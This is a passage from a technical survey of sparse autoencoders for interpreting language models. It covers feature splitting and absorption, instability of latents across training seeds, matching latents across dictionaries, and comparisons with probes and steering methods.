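A feature that has one latent in a small dictionary may be divided among several in a larger one, which is known as feature splitting. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, a dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, which seemed to be active on all base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens. One was active mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. The researchers recognized the third latent's pattern after noticing its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

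A larger dictionary splits latents because it can use the extra latents to improve the reconstruction without raising L0. Suppose base64 letters have the activation (1, 0.3) and base64 digits have (1, −0.3). One latent along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 on every such token. Two latents, one along each activation, leave no error, and only one is active on each token.

The narrower latents can reflect real differences in what the model does. The digit latent promotes much the same tokens as the letter latent, but promotes digits far less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins two neighboring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit.

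Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters with similar directions. A smaller dictionary would then summarize the same features with fewer latents, and its exact size would matter less. However, when they traced latents for mathematical and scientific text through dictionaries of increasing size, some latents split and others merged, so the latents did not form a neat tree.

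Splitting isn't necessarily a problem if all the parts are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L" in a Gemma Scope dictionary. They detect splitting by training a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. A jump in accuracy from one latent to two suggests that the dictionary has split the feature.

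### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because a latent that seems to represent a general feature does not activate on some tokens that have that feature. It arises when one feature, the child, occurs only with another, the parent. For example, the word "short" (the child) always starts with "s" (the parent).

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", perpendicular and both of length 1. The activation for "short" is then p + c, and a dictionary can reproduce it exactly in two ways:

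- With separate latents along p and c, both are active at strength 1. L0 is 2 and the L1 norm is 2.
- With a child latent along (p + c)/√2, only that latent is active, at strength √2. L0 is 1 and the L1 norm is about 1.41.

Both dictionaries activate only the parent latent on other words starting with "s". The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss under an L1 penalty, and under TopK it lets another latent be active. This works because the "short" feature never occurs without its parent. If it did, the combined latent would wrongly add the parent's direction on those tokens.

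The encoder can easily keep the parent latent inactive on p + c while it still activates on p, because an encoder direction of p − c gives activations of 0 and 1 respectively. If the combined latent has encoder direction √2c, both latents have an alignment score of 1, so the aligned training of Brzozowski and Chung does not rule out absorption. Matryoshka training addresses absorption more directly.

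Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made the second feature occur only when the first did, without changing how often either occurred. The first latent stopped responding when both features were present, and the second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

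The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One latent at layer 3 detected words starting with "s" with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for that word activated instead. To test whether this second latent also represented the first letter, a linear classifier was trained to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the main latent's typical activation on the words it detected, so it contributed about as much along the direction.

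Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the word's first letter. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, switching that latent off had no significant effect, so the model had been using the absorbed component.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders tested. Changing the sparsity only changed the type of error. The first-letter latents missed more cases at low L0 and gave more false alarms at high L0. This matters most for monitoring, because a latent for deception could look reliable on its top examples and still miss a kind of deception that has its own latent.

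### Mixing in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary with too few latents has the opposite problem, because several features must share a latent. Suppose p is now a direction for legal text and q a perpendicular direction for court citations, both of length 1, and the dictionary has only one latent for the two. Half of legal tokens are in citations, and citations occur only in legal text, so the activations p and p + q occur equally often.

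A latent along the legal direction p perfectly reconstructs legal text without citations but misses the citation direction q whenever a citation appears, for an average squared error of 0.5. Turning the latent about 32 degrees toward q lowers the average error to 0.19. The mixed latent still looks like a legal latent, but it adds 0.45 of q to the reconstruction of legal text without a citation. Switching it off would also disturb what the model represents about citations.

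Only one latent is active in either case, so the sparsity rule makes no difference. The mixing comes from minimizing reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure toward sparsity. A wider dictionary could represent q separately, but it would also leave room for more splitting and absorption. Matryoshka dictionaries may be vulnerable to both problems because their inner dictionaries are narrow by design.

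*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies how correlated features distort narrow dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues had seen a related effect in their smallest dictionaries, where some latents responded to every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Larger dictionaries replaced such a latent with many that responded to "P" in different contexts and promoted different continuations. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the model had many such features, which the small dictionary could not separate.

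### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a large dictionary does not reproduce the whole activation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2's residual stream. Explained variance ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, depending on the sparsity rule and L0. Because this measure uses squared lengths, even at 0.90 the typical length of the error is about 32% (√0.1) of the activation's typical distance from the average.

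Some of this error consists of features that the dictionary lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. The error falls if an added latent carries new information and rises if it duplicates something the smaller dictionary already has, because the stitched dictionary then counts that contribution twice.

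Researchers added latents from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while closer ones tended to increase it. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information entirely. Similarly, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

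Pythia-70M and GPT-4 both predicted text much worse when researchers replaced their activations with reconstructions, so what the reconstructions leave out matters to the model. These tests measure only the total effect on prediction, without identifying what is missing. The missing part may include rare features. A feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the variance, but it could determine what the model does on that token.

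A common workaround is to add the autoencoder's reconstruction error back as a separate term. Chanin and colleagues did this in their first-letter experiments so that inserting the autoencoder would not change the model's output. This makes the effect of switching off a latent easier to measure, but it does not explain whatever the model computes from the error term.

### Features with several dimensions

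Some properties may need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose activity arranged the days of the week in a circle. A circle is two-dimensional, so a single direction cannot represent a position on it.

A sparse autoencoder can still reconstruct a circle, but more than one set of latents will work. With four latents pointing north, south, east and west, any point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two of them. A point 30 degrees north of east, for example, is 0.87 east plus 0.5 north. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all four latents by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged, so the random starting weights determine which rotation training finds. Each latent then responds to an arbitrary arc, and someone who interpreted the four separately could miss the circle.

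Gerasimov and colleagues tested a version of this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained from different random starting weights almost always found the 80. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was partly reproducible.

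This suggests studying such latents as a group. The plane may be a sound unit of analysis even when no direction within it is.

### Changing only the random seed

If latents correspond to features of the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

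Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. The threshold for counting a latent as shared is not especially strict, since it allows directions about 45 degrees apart. The one-to-one matching rule did not cause the low figure either, because pairing each latent with its nearest neighbor gave almost the same result.

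Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. The latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that a person would recognize.

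Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ordinary and gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. These differences may explain why earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries found over 90% of latents were shared.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears across runs. The runs used the same data in the same order but different starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the earlier figure of 42%, but the two experiments differed in model, location in the model and dictionary size, and the 75% figure comes from a matching rule that ignored encoder directions.

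Most latents reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. The researchers call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table gives the shares of stable and unstable latents for several sparsity rules, all with 16,384 latents.

| Sparsity rule | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
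| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At a similar L0, the L1 penalty gave by far the most stable dictionary but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU reconstructed nearly as well as TopK and had about a third as many unstable latents. With TopK at an L0 of 64, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

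The best reply to these results is that the unstable latents matter less than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, making the unstable sets four times as large to compensate for how rarely those latents are active. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to detect simpler patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

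Unstable latents also have some structure. In each run, their directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main dimensions from one run accounted well for the unstable latents of another. One would expect this if different runs had divided the same subspace differently, as with the rotated latents on the circle. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent.

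When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, but automated explanations of the latents could still score well. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned than a plausible explanation is.

One remedy is to pool the latents from several autoencoders, remove near-duplicates and use those that reappear most often to start a new dictionary. When researchers tried this, the new dictionary needed only brief training to reconstruct activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The method requires training several autoencoders first.

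### The dispute over canonical units

Unstable latents are evidence against the idea that a dictionary could list a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. Results across seeds cast doubt on uniqueness, and stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues also argue that the latents of larger dictionaries can be divided.

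A sparse autoencoder can combine features in one latent even if the model represents them separately. With three colors and three shapes, for example, a small dictionary can have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with one, which gives it a lower L0. Unlike in absorption, neither feature has to imply the other.

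Stitching experiments gave evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers compared GPT-2 dictionaries of increasing size and found latents in the larger dictionary whose directions were close to those of several latents in the smaller one. If latents only split, each new latent would be close to just one latent in the smaller dictionary.

A second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, can split latents that combine several concepts. It is trained on the decoder directions of the first autoencoder and rewrites each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents. A latent for Einstein became a sum of meta-latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Many meta-latents also resembled latents from smaller sparse autoencoders trained directly on the model's activations.

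This resemblance matters because a sparse autoencoder returns a sparse code even for data without sparse structure, so a decomposition alone would prove little. The result still has two possible explanations. The Einstein latent may be a combination of more basic features that the autoencoder merged to use fewer active latents. Or the model may have a specific feature for Einstein that lies close to its feature for scientists because both have similar effects on its predictions. Bricken and colleagues explain their clusters of similar directions in the second way. Deciding between the two explanations would require testing whether later layers respond to Einstein as a unit or only to the parts.

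Some evidence counts against the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would converge on the true features. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less with one another, at least at the sizes and training lengths they tried. They regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

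### Matching latents that have split or been absorbed

The measured number of latents that two dictionaries share depends on how researchers match them. For example, one dictionary might have a single base64 latent while another splits it into latents for letters, digits and encoded text, all with the same decoder direction. One-to-one matching pairs the broad latent with one of the three and leaves the other two without a good match, even though the three together do the same job as the broad latent. Matching each latent to its nearest decoder direction instead pairs all three with the broad latent, which hides the split.

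Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, replace matching with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It works as follows:

1. Give each latent a weight equal to the average square of its strength, and scale the weights in each dictionary to add up to 1.
2. Measure how similarly latent j in the first dictionary and latent k in the second behave on the same text, using ρ = E[cⱼcₖ]/√(E[cⱼ²]E[cₖ²]), where E is the average over tokens. This is 1 if their strengths are always proportional and 0 if they are never active together.
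3. Set the cost of moving weight from j to k at 2(1 − ρ).
4. Find the cheapest plan that moves all the weight of the first dictionary onto the second, giving each latent there exactly its own weight. A small extra term in the objective spreads the weight more evenly and makes the plan easier to compute.

The plan can divide a latent among several others. If letters account for 50% of the broad base64 latent's weight, digits for 30% and encoded text for 20%, the plan splits it among the three corresponding latents in those proportions. Their values of ρ with the broad latent are the square roots of these shares, about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A matching rule that required a ρ of at least 0.7 would accept only the letters latent.

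Absorption can make one-to-one matching overstate the agreement between two dictionaries. Suppose a general feature occurs on 100 tokens at strength 1, and a specific feature also occurs on 20 of them at strength 1. The first dictionary has a separate latent for each feature. In the second, the specific latent has absorbed the general feature on those 20 tokens. The two general latents have a ρ of 0.89 and the two specific latents have a ρ of 1, so one-to-one matching accepts both pairs and misses the difference. The optimal transport plan sends 80% of the weight of the first dictionary's general latent to its counterpart and 20%, the share absorbed, to the absorbing latent.

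These exact results assume that the latents involved are the only ones. In a full dictionary, the same weight can go to any latent, so the shares are harder to interpret. For example, two autoencoders trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, each had a latent whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, a difference that a simple match would have hidden.

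The researchers also compared runs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model, with two dictionary sizes for each. The weakest latents, which held about 10% of the weight, accounted for 28% to 40% of the total disagreement between runs, while the strongest, which held about half of the weight, accounted for only 16% to 29%. This fits the finding that unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction.

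The results of transport depend on the text, the extra term and how similarity is defined, so there is no single right answer. Comparing decoder directions can also give a completely different result from comparing activity. If the latents for base64 letters and digits had the same decoder direction but were never active together, their cosine similarity would be 1 and their ρ would be 0. Suvorikova and colleagues also show that two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects on the output if the rest of the model responds only to the small difference between them.

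### What activates a latent and what it does

Even for a single latent, the text that activates it may not reveal its effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare what activates a latent with what it does, using only weights. They multiply the latent's encoder direction by the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens that would most strongly activate it. They multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the next-token scores to find the output tokens it promotes.

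A latent passes the test for one side if its tokens there form a coherent group, meaning that the top ten have similar spellings and embeddings and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one latent promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and related words.

Whether the input and output sides agree depends on the model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, about a quarter of latents passed on the output side, averaged over layers. The share was highest in the early and late layers, and the input side followed a similar pattern. The two sides are similar partly because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, and because the encoder and decoder directions in its autoencoders are closely aligned.

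Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices for the input and output sides, and the results differ between them. On the input side, the share of latents that passed was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. On the output side, it rose from almost zero to over 50% in the final layer. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% passed on either side. An early latent in Llama may therefore be simple to explain by the tokens that activate it, but not by the tokens it promotes.

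Liu and Deng checked the output side by switching off latents that had passed, using the text that activated each one most strongly. They compared the change in the score of each latent's top token with the change from switching off a latent of similar size that had not passed. The latent that had passed produced the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The predicted effects are therefore real, at least when the latents are very active.

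A latent that fails the output test can still affect the model. The test's calculation skips all the layers between the latent and the output, and those layers can turn an early latent's contribution into something quite different. Liu and Deng found that many latents affect which tokens the next attention layer attends to. They used the weights to identify latents that should concentrate a token's attention on a few other tokens, then switched those latents off. The median change in attention was at least 43 times as large as for comparison latents at the same position. An explanation based only on the text that activates such a latent would omit this effect on attention.

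## How sparse autoencoders compare with simpler methods

A dictionary that splits, absorbs or misses some features can still be useful if its latents perform a task better than simpler methods do. The main alternative is to fit a single direction to labeled examples. This takes far less compute than training a dictionary, but someone has to choose the concept in advance and supply text with and without it. Researchers have compared the two approaches on detecting a concept in text and on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses the concept.

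### Probes and difference-of-means vectors

A linear probe is a classifier that estimates from an activation h the probability that a concept is present:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training chooses the direction w and the offset b to minimize the cross-entropy loss on the labeled examples.

A difference-of-means vector needs no training. It is the average activation for text with the concept minus the average for text without it:

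v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

The dot product v · h measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers steer the model by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering.

These two directions can differ for the same reason that a latent's encoder and decoder directions can. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, d₁ was (1, 0), d₂ was (0.5, 0.866), and the direction (1, −0.577) detected the first feature without responding to the second. If the second feature is equally common and strong whether or not the first is present, its contribution cancels out of the difference of means, which then points along d₁. Training would move a probe toward (1, −0.577) because that reduces interference from the second feature. But that direction equals 1.33d₁ − 0.67d₂, so steering with it would also suppress the second feature.

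### Detecting concepts with latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets, each for a yes-or-no question such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the last token's activation at layer 20. They picked the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on the strengths of those latents alone. They expected this to help most when labels were scarce or unreliable, because the latents should already represent useful concepts.

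They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with the latent probes added to the options. Comparing the two AUCs shows whether the latents help someone who already has the ordinary methods.

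With plenty of balanced data, the selection process chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The process chose latent probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average test AUC did not improve. Latent probes also did not help when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.

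Latent probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. Its baseline used the maximum of each activation coordinate, which is a weak comparison without a privileged basis. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared latents pooled in this way with ordinary last-token probes, the latents did better on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% without pooling. The figure fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline that learned which tokens to use. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more tokens.

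Across eight autoencoder designs, from the 2023 ReLU version to Matryoshka, newer designs had slightly higher probing accuracy, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically written explanations of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods learned from 144 synthetic examples per concept. The detection test included near misses, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

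In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it toward the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that only repeats the concept's name scores zero.

The table shows averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both tasks.

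| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labeled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the latent with labeled data closed most of the gap in detection. The dictionary often had a suitable latent, but choosing by explanation selected the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor explanations account for at least part of the weak result. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the synthetic texts were easy to tell apart, and the test is of little use for ranking the better methods.

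Choosing a latent that detects the concept well did not improve steering, however. Detection and steering also differed among the supervised directions. The probe and the difference of means detected concepts almost equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. We would expect this from the example with two overlapping features, although AxBench did not test that explanation.

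### Better ways to choose latents

Later work revised the steering result more than the detection result. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, chose latents by their effect on the output:

1. Use the latent's decoder direction to find the 20 tokens it should promote most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified.
3. Give the latent a high output score if one of those 20 tokens becomes likely.

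For latents with high output scores, the activating tokens rarely matched the tokens the latents promoted. In Gemma-2-9B, removing latents with an output score below 0.1 raised the average AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the scores AxBench had reported for latents at these layers, which were 0.191 and 0.140.

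Only part of that improvement came from the filter, since the study's unfiltered latents already scored well above AxBench's figures. The researchers suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. They also copied the other methods' scores from AxBench rather than rerunning them. The filter removes concepts along with their latents, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the other methods' averages. The study shows that many poor results came from latents with little direct effect on the output, but it does not establish that latents match LoRA on the same concepts.

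Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic explanations with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent matched "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom in other posts. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site and chose a steering strength for each pair.

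On several sites, the latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. But the concepts were different, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's, perhaps because tags are simpler than automatic explanations. The results are also hard to compare with AxBench's because only the best pairs were kept. They show that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it has one for whatever concept a user wants.

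Removing the output score from the selection process made only a modest difference. Latents that closely matched human tags usually steered toward those tags, so accurate labels may matter as much as a direct test of a latent's effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents most correlated with a behavior is not the best way to steer it, and suggests adding related latents that feature splitting has separated. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of latents that did not respond enough even at the highest steering strength tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36.

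### Single latents and mean differences

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, compared single latents with the mean difference in activations between paired prompts. One prompt in each pair includes an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, and the other leaves it out. To find candidate latents, Xie listed the most active ones on the last token of each prompt and removed those that also ranked highly without the instruction.

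The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first three rows test output format on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The other rows are sets of math word problems, where an answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output. The last column uses a written instruction or one added word instead of steering.

| Task | Mean difference | Best single latent | Prompt only |
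|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6 | 43.9 | 67.1 ("JSON") |
| Lowercase | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 (instruction) |
| Uppercase | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 (instruction) |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 13.0 | 18.9 | 18.4 ("Since") |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | 58.7 | 52.2 | 58.2 ("First") |
| SVAMP, Gemma-2-9B | 56.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 ("to") |

Neither method is better on every task. Xie concludes that latents do better on math, which is true for most of the datasets but not for GSM8K on the larger model. The math gains are also close to those from one well-chosen word, and a prompt with eight worked examples did better than all of them, reaching 69.7% on GSM8K with Gemma-2-9B. Each result comes from a single run. Latents failed completely when the task was to include a particular word, because the same latents were active with and without the instruction.

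The best uppercase latent had an automatically generated explanation about rules in user agreements. Searching by explanation would have missed this latent, so here too the researcher needed contrasting examples to find it.

### What random transformers imply

These comparisons matter because autoencoders' interpretability scores are often similar for trained and random transformers, as Heap and colleagues found. Their random models included Pythia with its weights from before training, a version with every weight matrix redrawn at random using the trained matrix's mean and variance, and a version that also redrew the weights this way but kept the trained token embeddings. The scores remained similar when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text.

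One possible explanation is that random layers largely preserve the sparse structure of text. Another is that they create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues built toy models in which both are plausible, but left the question open.

The main contrary evidence comes from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. On this view, the random-model control is hardest to pass on the kind of data that language models use.

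The control matters more to researchers who want to understand the model than to those who only want to find patterns in the text.

### Discovering unknown concepts

After the probing and AxBench results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, according to Peng and colleagues. They argue in a position paper that such evidence covers only half of what the method can do. In detection and steering, the user names a concept first and can then target it directly with labeled data or a prompt. A sparse autoencoder should be more useful when the user wants to find out which concepts matter.

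The paper's clearest example is work by Rajiv Movva, one of its authors, and colleagues on what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on headline embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model explain them. They used the explanations as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, prompting a language model or using the embeddings directly, and raters found them more helpful.

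The example supports the argument well because it has baselines and its results are easy to check. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines would be a poor detector but can still suggest the right hypothesis. The random-transformer control also does little to weaken the result, because the claim is about the headlines and not the model that produced the embeddings.

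The other main example, by Lindsey and colleagues, is about the model itself. A language model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model planned its rhyme. The study used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, and Peng and colleagues describe no comparison with a simpler method. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the finding by intervening on the model, so discovering concepts and acting on those already found are not fully separate uses.

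The probing study is less favorable to sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find previously unknown problems in two datasets. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation led the researchers to discover that the AI texts tended to end in a period and the human texts in a space. But ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabeled sentences in CoLA, and when the researchers ran the second dataset's classifier on general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

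The researchers ran those baseline checks after they knew what to look for, which made the checks easier than the original search. A probe gives only one direction, which may combine several causes, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary gives researchers many candidates to inspect separately. Sparse autoencoders therefore plausibly have an advantage in discovery, but it is smaller than it looks if researchers don't try a simple classifier first.

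Peng and colleagues propose auditing language models as another use, for example to find undesirable behaviors that nobody thought to test for. Some existing work comes close to this. Movva and colleagues used latents to study the human preference data used to train chatbots, and found that people sometimes favored toxic responses. Tjuatja and Neubig used them to find differences between versions of a model. Missing a concept is a bigger problem in such work than finding a false lead, because researchers can only check the leads they have. Since dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different latents, an audit that finds no latent for a harmful behavior is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

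## Linear maps between two models and the directions they connect

A dictionary may also help describe how two models' activations are related. Bricken and colleagues paired latents from two models by their activity on the same text, but this pairing does not show how to convert one model's activations into the other's. A cross-model map does this conversion with one matrix and an offset. The map is easy to fit, but its matrix contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and reading them individually does not show which directions in the first model correspond to which in the second.

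### Fitting an affine map

Run two models, A and B, on the same text. For each token, let x be the activation at one layer of A and y the activation at one layer of B. An affine map predicts y from x:

y ≈ Px + p

Fitting finds the matrix P and offset p that minimize the average squared distance between the prediction and B's real activation. If x has 512 entries and y has 768, P contains 393,216 numbers. A token-by-token fit is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, because they then split the text into the same tokens.

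A second map goes the other way, x ≈ Qy + q. Even when the two activations have the same number of entries, this map is generally not the inverse of the first, because least squares moves predictions toward the average in both directions whenever the relationship is noisy. For example, suppose each activation is a single number and the two have correlation ρ. The least-squares slope from x to y is ρ times the ratio of y's standard deviation to x's, and the slope back is ρ times the inverse ratio, so the two slopes multiply to ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, mapping x to B and back leaves it at 81% of its original distance from its average.

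### Singular values measure gain

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into paired directions. For the A-to-B map it gives

Px = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

The map takes the component of x along the source direction v₁, multiplies it by σ₁ and places the result along the target direction u₁. It does the same for each further pair and adds the results. The source directions are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the target directions. The multipliers σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest.

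A pair with a high gain can contribute little to the prediction. Suppose A's activations vary by about 0.01 along a source direction with a gain of 10, and by about 5 along another with a gain of 1. The first pair contributes about 0.1 to the prediction and the second about 5, but the SVD ranks the first pair higher. The single-number case shows that gain also combines two unrelated things, how well x predicts y and how large y's variation is compared with x's.

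As in PCA, perpendicular directions cannot all match features whose directions are not perpendicular, so a single pair may connect a mixture of features in model A to a mixture in model B.

### A rotation has no preferred pairs

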